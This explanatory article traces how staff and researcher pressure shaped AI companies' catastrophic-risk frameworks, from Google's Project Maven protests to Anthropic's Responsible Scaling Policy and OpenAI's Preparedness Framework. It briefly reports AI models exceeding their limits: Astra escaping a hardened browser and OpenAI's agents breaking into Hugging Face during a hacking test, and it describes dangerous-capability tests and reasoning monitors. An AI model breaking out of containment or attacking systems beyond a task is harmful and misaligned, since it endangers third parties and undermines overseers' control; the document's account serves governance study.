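# Employee and researcher pressure as a cause of catastrophic-risk frameworks at AI companies

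## What the frameworks are and how staff can influence them

A catastrophic-risk framework is a company's published policy that ties tests for dangerous AI capabilities to safeguards the company promises to apply. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September of that year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies of this broad type by December 2025.

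The companies adopted the first frameworks voluntarily, possibly in part because of their own employees. Researchers drafted policy inside the companies, chose where to work, resigned publicly and signed open letters. Their influence is hard to measure because founders, governments and customers sometimes wanted similar things at the same time.

### What a framework contains

The core is a conditional promise. Looking back in 2026, Anthropic described the original RSP as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in biology that could help someone make a weapon, then the company should bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run it.)

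To turn that into a working policy, a company needs four things. The first is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. The second is a set of tests for whether a model has reached that level. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, since a superficial test will make a dangerous model look safe. The third is the safeguards themselves, such as filters on requests, limits on who gets access, and security around the weights. The fourth is a decision procedure, because somebody has to declare that a model has reached the threshold and that the safeguards are good enough.

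METR found safeguards on release and some form of accountability in all twelve policies, but capability thresholds in only nine. Eight companies had stated conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two threshold levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Until OpenAI has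 specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level, it must "halt further development".

A model called Astra reached that threshold in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions.

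OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore assembled a new test set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), having planned to give only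 a small group of testers its advanced cyber functions at first.

OpenAI only partly halted development. It held back some large training runs, one of them until 28 August, and continued smaller work under tighter controls. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, makes a recommendation, top management can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The decision therefore depends heavily on the employees who describe the threat, build the test and read the results.

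Stopping also costs money. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability and cited the competitive harm from its September pause. A company that binds itself alone can lose ground to rivals that don't, so it makes sense to ask what pushed any company to do it.

### Catastrophic risk, present harm and liability

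Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage. OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The standard example is a person with basic scientific training using a model to make a known biological weapon.

Present harm is harm that AI products already do to identifiable people. For example, a model that an employer uses to sort job applications might mark down qualified candidates because of their ethnicity.

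Liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm that its product or conduct has caused. For example, a court might order a company to pay damages after its chatbot gives a customer the wrong dose for a medicine and the customer falls ill. Liability concerns who bears the cost of harm, so it can follow from a catastrophe as well as from a single injury. A company can also cause present harm without being liable, if no law makes it pay.

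Frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's selection rules nearly guarantee this. To become a fully tracked category, a risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome at the same scale with the tools of 2021. Its damage must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biased hiring would be unlikely to meet either condition, however many people it affects. In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation and disinformation from the framework and said it would handle them through its terms of service, for instance by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns (Fortune, 2025).

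There are exceptions. METR notes that Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and that the chip maker NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale. So a company can include present harm in its framework if it wants to.

### Four channels of influence

Employees can draft the policy. Those who describe the threats or set the thresholds shape the company's promise before outsiders see it. Drafting continues after publication: Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the RSP up to May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a ninth. Drafting is probably the most direct way for staff to influence the policy and the hardest to observe, because employees who succeed at it have no reason to complain in public.

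Staff can also influence the frameworks by choosing where to work. If enough good candidates prefer the company with the more careful policy, its competitors have a reason to copy that policy, even if nobody demands it.

Any employee can resign, but a resignation puts pressure on a company only if managers or the public learn what the person objected to. People also leave AI companies because they want better research conditions or more money, or because they are exhausted, so a departure from a safety team is not necessarily a protest.

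Lastly, staff can speak up, alone or together, inside the company or outside it. Anthropic has a formal policy for reporting breaches of its RSP internally. The policy forbids retaliation, and in early 2026 Anthropic extended it to allow informal inquiries. Staff who speak up outside the company usually do so through open letters or complaints to regulators.

When a firm or other organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave or try to change it from within. The standard names for these responses, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is simple, but it shows managers only that something is wrong. Voice gives them more information about the problem, but it takes effort and may fail. It works better when managers believe that the people complaining could leave.

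Hirschman also argued, less obviously, that easy exit can ruin voice. The people who care most about quality notice a decline first and would complain hardest, but they are also the first to leave if a good alternative exists. His example was Nigeria's state railway. Once lorries offered an alternative, the shippers who most minded bad service switched to them. The treasury covered the railway's losses, so its managers hardly felt the lost business, and they no longer had to listen to their most demanding customers. In his account, loyalty slows this process by keeping people inside long enough to argue.

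The same could happen at an AI company. A safety researcher who dislikes a decision can often find work at a rival within weeks, and after a few such departures the company may meet no resistance when it next weakens its framework. But a researcher who resigns and explains why uses both exit and voice, and can talk to journalists and legislators whom an employee might not dare to approach.

Hirschman also considered harms that people can't escape by leaving. An official who quits over a reckless foreign policy still lives in the country that goes to war, so officials have a reason to stay and argue. The same reason applies to someone who thinks AI could kill people on a large scale. But Hirschman also saw a danger that people who stay for this reason can put off resigning indefinitely, while their superiors get used to a dissenter who causes them no trouble.

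### Why researchers have bargaining power

A threat to leave matters only if the company would struggle to replace the person. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that AI researchers are hard to replace. Thousands of people could fill most jobs at an ordinary software company, but one technologist told the essay's author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but the work can require years of doctoral-level training, so the supply of candidates cannot increase quickly. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year.

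The essay rests on the author's experience and private conversations, not on measurements. It concedes that staff influence is limited, because executives control the budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more for training a single model, and because others replace those who resign. Its most dramatic example shows that employees can also use their bargaining power against oversight. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to supervise the chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed him, and employees got him back by threatening to leave en masse.

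Employees' leverage also depends on whose skills are scarce. Brookings describes a shortage of people who can extend what models do. Safety staff, the employees who study or work to reduce catastrophic risk, gain leverage from this shortage if they have the same skills or if the model builders take their side. An ethics or policy specialist may have much less leverage.

### How to test a claim that staff caused a policy

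A company that publishes a policy after a staff campaign may have been planning to publish it anyway. Five tests help to determine whether the campaign influenced the company.

1. The pressure came first. This rules out some claims quickly, but it suits public campaigns better than drafting, where there may be no dated demand to find.

2. The published text contains what the staff asked for. A specific match, such as a reporting channel that employees had requested, counts for more than a general promise of caution. The text can also point elsewhere. In footnotes to its 2025 framework OpenAI credits Meta's framework for part of its criteria and notes that its reports parallel those in Anthropic's RSP, which suggests imitation of competitors.

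3. Participants say so. Their testimony is valuable and seldom neutral, since departing employees like to think they mattered and executives like to appear to act unprompted. When Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He may well be right, but his word alone cannot settle it.

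4. Companies without such staff behaved differently. This comparison works best for the period before May 2024. In that month sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, according to METR, and since then the mere existence of one is weak evidence about a company's employees.

5. No other cause explains the result as well. The main rivals are the founders' own beliefs, pressure from governments, demands from customers, fear of future regulation, and incidents.

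Incidents and laws have both clearly shaped the frameworks. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and by August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The breach is enough to explain these steps without a staff campaign. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit California's and the European Union's rules. It has a section on harmful manipulation, a subject the company had taken out of its main framework a year earlier.

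A framework's existence and its contents can also have different causes. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how they define their thresholds, but the passages METR quotes leave the choice of thresholds to the developer. A legislature may therefore be the reason a framework exists, while a handful of employees decide how dangerous a model has to be before the company must act.

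## 2014 to 2021: the first staff campaigns and what they won

### DeepMind's terms of sale

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted Google to promise that it would never put their technology to military use and that an independent ethics board would oversee any AGI they built. They could insist on these terms because Facebook also wanted the company. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Facebook's offer would have paid the founders twice as much, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to put an ethics board in the contract.

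The fullest account of the deal is Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, which draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. One of them described an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that gave the board legal control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it came into being. Nobody outside could check what the board did. Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet* reported that Hassabis said early on that he would name its members "at some point", but their names were still secret in 2019. The Guardian asked about the board several times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that it had convened and was "progressing very well". Lovely reports that it met only once, in 2015. The board perhaps had little to decide before AGI existed, because its authority began only then.

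In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google. They stayed after Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff. Threatening to leave still won them concessions, but these were now financial rather than about oversight.

DeepMind also tried outside oversight of a present harm, the misuse of patient records, when Suleyman set up an independent panel in 2016 to review the company's health division. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. Hodson's sources say that Suleyman had scoffed at giving it the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head defended the panel, saying its members could speak openly. Google took over the division in November 2018, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice.

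The promise about military use outlasted the board but was not permanent. By April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, as Perrigo (2025) pointed out to Hassabis in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. When DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in 2026, their demands again included an independent ethics body.

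The founders were selling their company and had a second potential buyer, so their terms count only loosely as staff pressure. But the terms show that people who built AI were bargaining over an extreme risk, the control of AGI, four years before Google's wider workforce organised against a military contract.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help select targets. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on it. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The letter opened with their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce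 a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

By mid-May the petition had nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen employees had resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Besides Maven, some of those who resigned also objected to Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and to its record on diversity. More than a thousand AI researchers backed the employees in a separate letter.

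About two weeks after news of the resignations, Google told staff that it would not seek another Maven contract when the existing one ran out in 2019. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* attributes the decision to the backlash. Google also promised new ethical principles and published them in June.

Google's AI Principles listed seven aims, among them avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. They also ruled out four kinds of application: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

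This is the clearest case of staff influence in the period. The pressure began about two months before Google published its text, which partly matches the staff letter but falls short of it in important ways. Google let the contract run to its end, banned weapons but not military work, and remained the judge of its own compliance. Palantir, which sells mainly to large clients and has less to fear from public opinion, took over Maven, so a company under different pressures did behave differently. The contract was also small for Google, which probably helped. Press reports in 2018 put its initial value at between $9 million and $15 million, although managers hoped for much more later.

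In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The missing certifications might have been enough on their own to make Google withdraw.

The Principles listed forbidden uses but, unlike a catastrophic-risk framework, had no tests for dangerous capabilities and no safeguards that a test result would trigger. They also gave employees no say over the next project. In August 2018 staff learned of Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China, and started another open letter. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes two anonymous employees who complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked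 out for a day over sexual harassment. The protest helped end the rule that forced employees to take disputes to arbitration instead of court, but only for full-time staff.

### How the weapons pledge ended

In February 2025 Google rewrote the Principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that many companies and countries now had capable models, so Google's restraint achieved less, and that Western democratic values were under threat. He said that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons and that the company's values had not changed: "We're the same people who we were yesterday." Two months later he told Perrigo that helping with cyber defence and biosecurity was arguably a moral duty.

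Neither argument concerns Google's employees. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that Google cracked down on internal communication after Maven and closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. She said layoffs across the industry then made staff more cautious. She is one former employee with a strong view of the company, but her account fits the sequence of events. Google kept the pledge while employees could readily organise to defend it, and removed it after organising became harder.

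### The external ethics council

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. Two of the appointments angered staff. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had opposed legal protections for transgender people, and Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company that worked with the military. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for James's removal, and on 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council.

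The petitioners wanted Google to remove one member, but Google scrapped the whole body, which was arguably a worse result than the one they had asked for. The body would not have been much of a check on Google, since it had only an advisory role and planned to meet four times that year, but Google also gave up very little by scrapping it.

### The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

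Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied how AI systems discriminate and mislead. In 2020 they and several colleagues, some outside Google, wrote a paper on large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

The published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), makes four main criticisms:

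- Training can use a great deal of energy. The paper cites an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for developing one model, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.
- The training text over-represents some groups. OpenAI had collected the text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men.
- The datasets are too large for anyone to document properly.
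- Fluent output leads readers to see meaning and intent where there is only a statistical pattern.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff that he later made public. He wrote that Gebru's group had sent the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although the rules asked for two weeks, and that the reviewers found it ignored too much relevant work, such as research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. This objection had some merit. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated that the carbon estimate was about 88 times too high for a company with equipment as efficient as Google's. But conference reviewers can deal with missing citations, and members of the Ethical AI team replied that Google often approved papers at a day's notice.

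Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She said she would remove her name if she learned who had reviewed the paper and how they had decided, and that otherwise she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, criticising the company's record on diversity and urging colleagues to stop putting work into programmes that changed nothing. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had fired her. Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation, and cited the mailing-list message as a reason for ending her employment immediately.

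About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders signed a petition in her support, asking Google to explain the decision and commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Her team also asked Google to reinstate her. Pichai apologised for the distrust her departure caused and promised a review.

Mitchell used a script to search her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, accusing her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

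On the same day, Dean announced the outcome of the review without publishing its findings. He said Google would judge its most senior managers partly on diversity, handle sensitive departures differently and simplify its review of research papers. Google had just put Marian Croak, a respected engineering executive, in charge of its work on responsible AI, and in May it said it would double the number of researchers on AI ethics to 200. Later cuts to ethics teams across the industry suggest that such gains can easily be lost.

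Google did not reinstate either woman. Samy Bengio, a senior research manager who had been Gebru's boss and had supported her, resigned in April. Google failed to suppress the paper, which appeared at a conference in March. But the protest did not visibly slow the technology that the paper criticised. In May 2021 Google presented LaMDA, a new large language model for conversation.

### Belfield's explanation, and where the Gebru case strains it

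In an analysis published ten months before Gebru's dismissal, University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield used two bodies of theory to try to explain why AI researchers and technology workers had won as much as they had by 2019.

Belfield analysed AI researchers partly as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want the same policy. The atomic scientists who shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 are an earlier example. Such groups persuade best on new and uncertain questions, when they can reach decision-makers early, have data that others respect, and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers met most of these conditions. They attended the same conferences and had a habit of organising. In 2018, for instance, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over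 a suspected autonomous-weapons project, and KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

Belfield also drew on bargaining theory and, like the Brookings essay, argued that AI researchers had power because they were hard to replace. Specialists with little experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year in 2018. Large consumer companies also worry about their public image. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Hassabis said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet". Belfield listed the lack of unions and the wide use of non-disclosure agreements as weaknesses in their position. He expected the supply of trained people to grow and the debate to become more political, and he left open whether staff would stay united.

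Most of the favourable conditions still held in December 2020. Google depended on public goodwill, the story got worldwide coverage, and Belfield had singled out bias as a subject with respected data. On a simple reading of his analysis, Gebru's supporters should have done about as well as the opponents of Maven.

Part of the difference is that staff were more united over Maven. Nearly 4,000 employees signed the Maven petition, almost 5% of the roughly 85,000 at Google's parent company. About 2% signed the Gebru petition, when the workforce had grown to 135,000. Experts were also divided over the Gebru paper, which Dean, one of the best-known engineers in the field, disputed on scientific grounds. With Maven, nobody in management could claim to know better than the staff whether it was right to help select drone targets.

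Scarce expertise also gave Gebru's side less leverage, because Google could keep building language models without the leaders of its Ethical AI team. The paper questioned a technology central to Google's business, so accepting its argument would have cost the company far more than giving up one Pentagon contract.

Belfield may explain the contrast better in an appendix than in his main argument. The appendix describes employees as a "veto player", a party whose consent is needed for a change. The government and some managers wanted AI companies to do more military work, but enough employees refused to prevent the change. The campaign against the ethics council worked in the same way, since Google only had to drop something it had barely started. Gebru's supporters had nothing to veto because her dismissal had already happened. They needed Google to reverse a decision and change how it treated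 research, and refusing to cooperate is much less effective for that.

Employees won limits on military work and the removal of unwelcome appointees, both small concessions for Google. The protest over bias research concerned a main product, and it won only changes in procedure. The subject of the protest doesn't fully explain the difference, because the petition against James was also about discrimination and succeeded within days. A catastrophic-risk framework restricts a company's main product too, so employees who wanted one could not count on winning it with a petition like the one against Maven.

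## 2021 to 2023: safety researchers and the first frameworks

### Anthropic's founding

At the end of 2020, OpenAI announced that its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving. His sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy, left around the same time, as did several people who had built GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. In 2021 they founded Anthropic and said it would put safety first.

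Explaining the split in later interviews, Amodei said the group believed that models would keep getting more capable as companies made them bigger, but that making them safe would take separate work. He denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, its main investor. He thought it was more productive to build their own company than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

Critics doubt that Anthropic's founders were cautious people escaping a reckless company. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up in steps. In January 2020, he and several other future founders also published research on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, more computing power and more parameters (the numbers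 that training adjusts). The critics say this research showed every competitor how to build better models, and that Anthropic then became another competitor.

Amodei had argued inside OpenAI that it should build large models quickly but delay releasing them, so that it had time to work on safety before less careful developers caught up. His critics answer that nobody else was then training language models on that scale, and that Google's executives fully committed only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back until after ChatGPT's release. Any estimate of how much the founders sped up the field overall is a guess.

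"Pressure" mostly doesn't describe what the people who left OpenAI and started Anthropic did next. Their departure was an exit in Hirschman's sense, and it had no visible effect on OpenAI's policy. OpenAI published no framework for almost three years, and it had lost many of the employees most likely to ask for one. At Anthropic, their beliefs about risk became policy because they ran the company. The word fits better for the employees they later hired. People worried about AI risk had encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic because of the promise it had made, and those engineers could leave if the company broke it.

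### Who wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei said that he had spent 10% to 20% of his time on the RSP for three months, written several drafts from scratch and devised its system of safety levels. One of his co-founders had spent half their time on it over the same period. Amodei recommended this level of involvement to other companies, partly because it showed employees that their leaders took safety seriously. The signal came from managers rather than staff, but managers probably wouldn't send it unless they thought their staff cared about safety.

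The basic idea came from outside the company. Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that researched alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He left in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team, ARC Evals, later became METR. A week after Anthropic released the RSP, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the general idea. It credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and said its advice had been instrumental in designing the tests.

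These people knew one another. Christiano and Amodei had worked together at OpenAI and in 2017 had co-written a paper on training AI systems from human preferences, the technique that later helped turn language models into usable chatbots. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, and was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, and the board must consult it before changing the RSP. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* was surprised to see people from Open Philanthropy's network in all the powerful roles.

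The RSP was therefore the work of a small group of researchers, some of whom managed the company while others advised it. The chief executive and the outside experts wanted much the same thing, whereas in most accounts of staff influence, employees want something and managers resist. Other Anthropic employees surely contributed, but the published accounts don't show what they added or whether they disagreed with the founders about anything important.

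### What the first version promised

The RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covers models that pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because its information about biological weapons was either available elsewhere or too unreliable to help much. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

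To test for self-copying, Anthropic listed five example tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One required the model to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys, and another required it to write a worm that spread to poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. ARC Evals specialised in this kind of test and advised on these ones, so this is probably the part of the text that most clearly reflects its work.

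Anthropic also had to account for the risk that a model would gain a dangerous ability between two tests. It promised to test each time a model's effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in training methods, had quadrupled, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model would become dangerous only at six times the effective compute needed to reach that threshold. A model just below the threshold at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which leaves some margin. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on an estimate of where the danger begins, and nobody had a reliable way to make one.

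Anthropic promised to pause training a model if it came close to a level for which the safeguards were not ready. This pledge was the boldest part of the document, and Anthropic also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The one large exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen the rules after consulting governments. METR suggested a broader exception, under which a company could continue if its competitors' progress had become unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

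The policy gave employees two things they had not publicly campaigned for. Anthropic appointed an officer to report to the board on whether the company was keeping its promises, and it said that by the time it reached ASL-3, staff would be able to report breaches anonymously. The policy covered only catastrophes that a model causes directly, on much the same scale as in OpenAI's later definition, and left bias, misinformation and privacy to other work.

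### What the authors wanted from it

Amodei described the RSP as a prototype for regulation and hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety. Anthropic similarly argued in its announcement that a company has a commercial reason to solve a safety problem if it can't train its next model until it does.

METR wanted a policy that could appeal both to people who favoured a halt to AI development and to people who thought the danger was far off. Companies would stop development if tests found something dangerous and otherwise continue. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. In October 2023 it edited its post to make clearer that it did not see them as a substitute for regulation, after some readers worried that others would think it did.

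Christiano was blunter about the limits. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he estimated that a very good responsible scaling policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He admitted that this could still leave a lot of risk and that "responsible" might not be the right name. He thought Anthropic's thresholds would very probably trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, but he called the tests rough and wanted independent oversight of policy changes, which needed only the board's approval. He also wanted pressure on other developers to adopt something at least as good. One commenter replied that a company whose own staff and trustees judge the danger could use such a policy to keep growing and escape accountability. The commenter also said that lobbying governments to adopt it amounted to regulatory capture.

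Accounts differ on whether RSPs were meant to commit companies to a pause. Karnofsky, by then a full-time Anthropic employee, wrote in 2026 that he had wanted RSPs to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to give regulators tested practices to build on, and to create agreement about the risks. He said a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in 2026, however, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the original to him as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. This is only one person's recollection, but the first version did put the promise to pause in bold type, so the employees' description had a basis in the text.

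### The British government's request

Meanwhile, Britain was preparing an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. It opened formal talks with companies on 4 September, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Later that month the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists replies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

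The government asked about nine subjects, ranging from the security of model weights to labels on AI-generated images. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", was effectively a catastrophic-risk framework. It included a level of danger at which a company would slow down or pause, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Donelan telling the House of Commons that Britain had "secured" the publication of the policies.

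Her claim is too strong for Anthropic. The company released the RSP on 19 September, after its chief executive had worked on it for three months. If those months ran up to publication, he started in about June, well before the request. But the British government had announced the summit in June, and in July the White House had obtained voluntary safety promises from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Anthropic wrote that it had designed the RSP in the spirit of ARC Evals' work "as well as emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Many ASL-2 measures overlap with the White House promises. So politicians probably influenced the timing and some of the easier commitments, while the stricter ones came from elsewhere.

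In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government's request, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea, agreed that such a policy was essential, and added that "this" had motivated the RSP. "This" could mean the government's support or the company's own conviction.

The British government may have asked the companies for something that a few researchers had first suggested to it. Christiano was on the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce by the day the RSP was published. In its post, METR mentions a speech by Donelan on responsible scaling and says it had been consulting several parties on the idea.

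All seven companies received the same request from the government, but only Anthropic had a full framework by the summit. OpenAI published one in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in 2025. The request alone can't explain why the dates differ so much. The companies that moved first had senior people who already believed in catastrophic risk, but they also had some of the most capable models, and so more reason to worry.

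There is strong evidence that safety researchers influenced the RSP by helping to draft it. Amodei, Anthropic and METR give matching accounts of its origin, and the text includes the kind of tests ARC Evals specialised in. All three have an interest in looking far-sighted, but nobody has offered a competing account of who wrote it. There is no comparable evidence that protest by Anthropic's employees played a part. The founders' beliefs are enough to explain the policy, and the founders counted as safety staff only in their previous jobs.

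### OpenAI's Preparedness team and framework

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, led by the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry, on 26 October 2023, a day before the British government published the companies' replies. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* mentions the White House promises and the coming summit in its first paragraph. The team would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests, protective measures and oversight rules. According to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, OpenAI told the summit's hosts that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, and it kept that name.

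In his 9 December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023), Madry explained how his team fitted alongside two others. The Safety Systems team dealt with people misusing OpenAI's existing products. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised in July to give a large share of its computing power, worried about future AI systems that might become harmful by themselves. Preparedness covered what people might do with more capable models. It would track four dangers: personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

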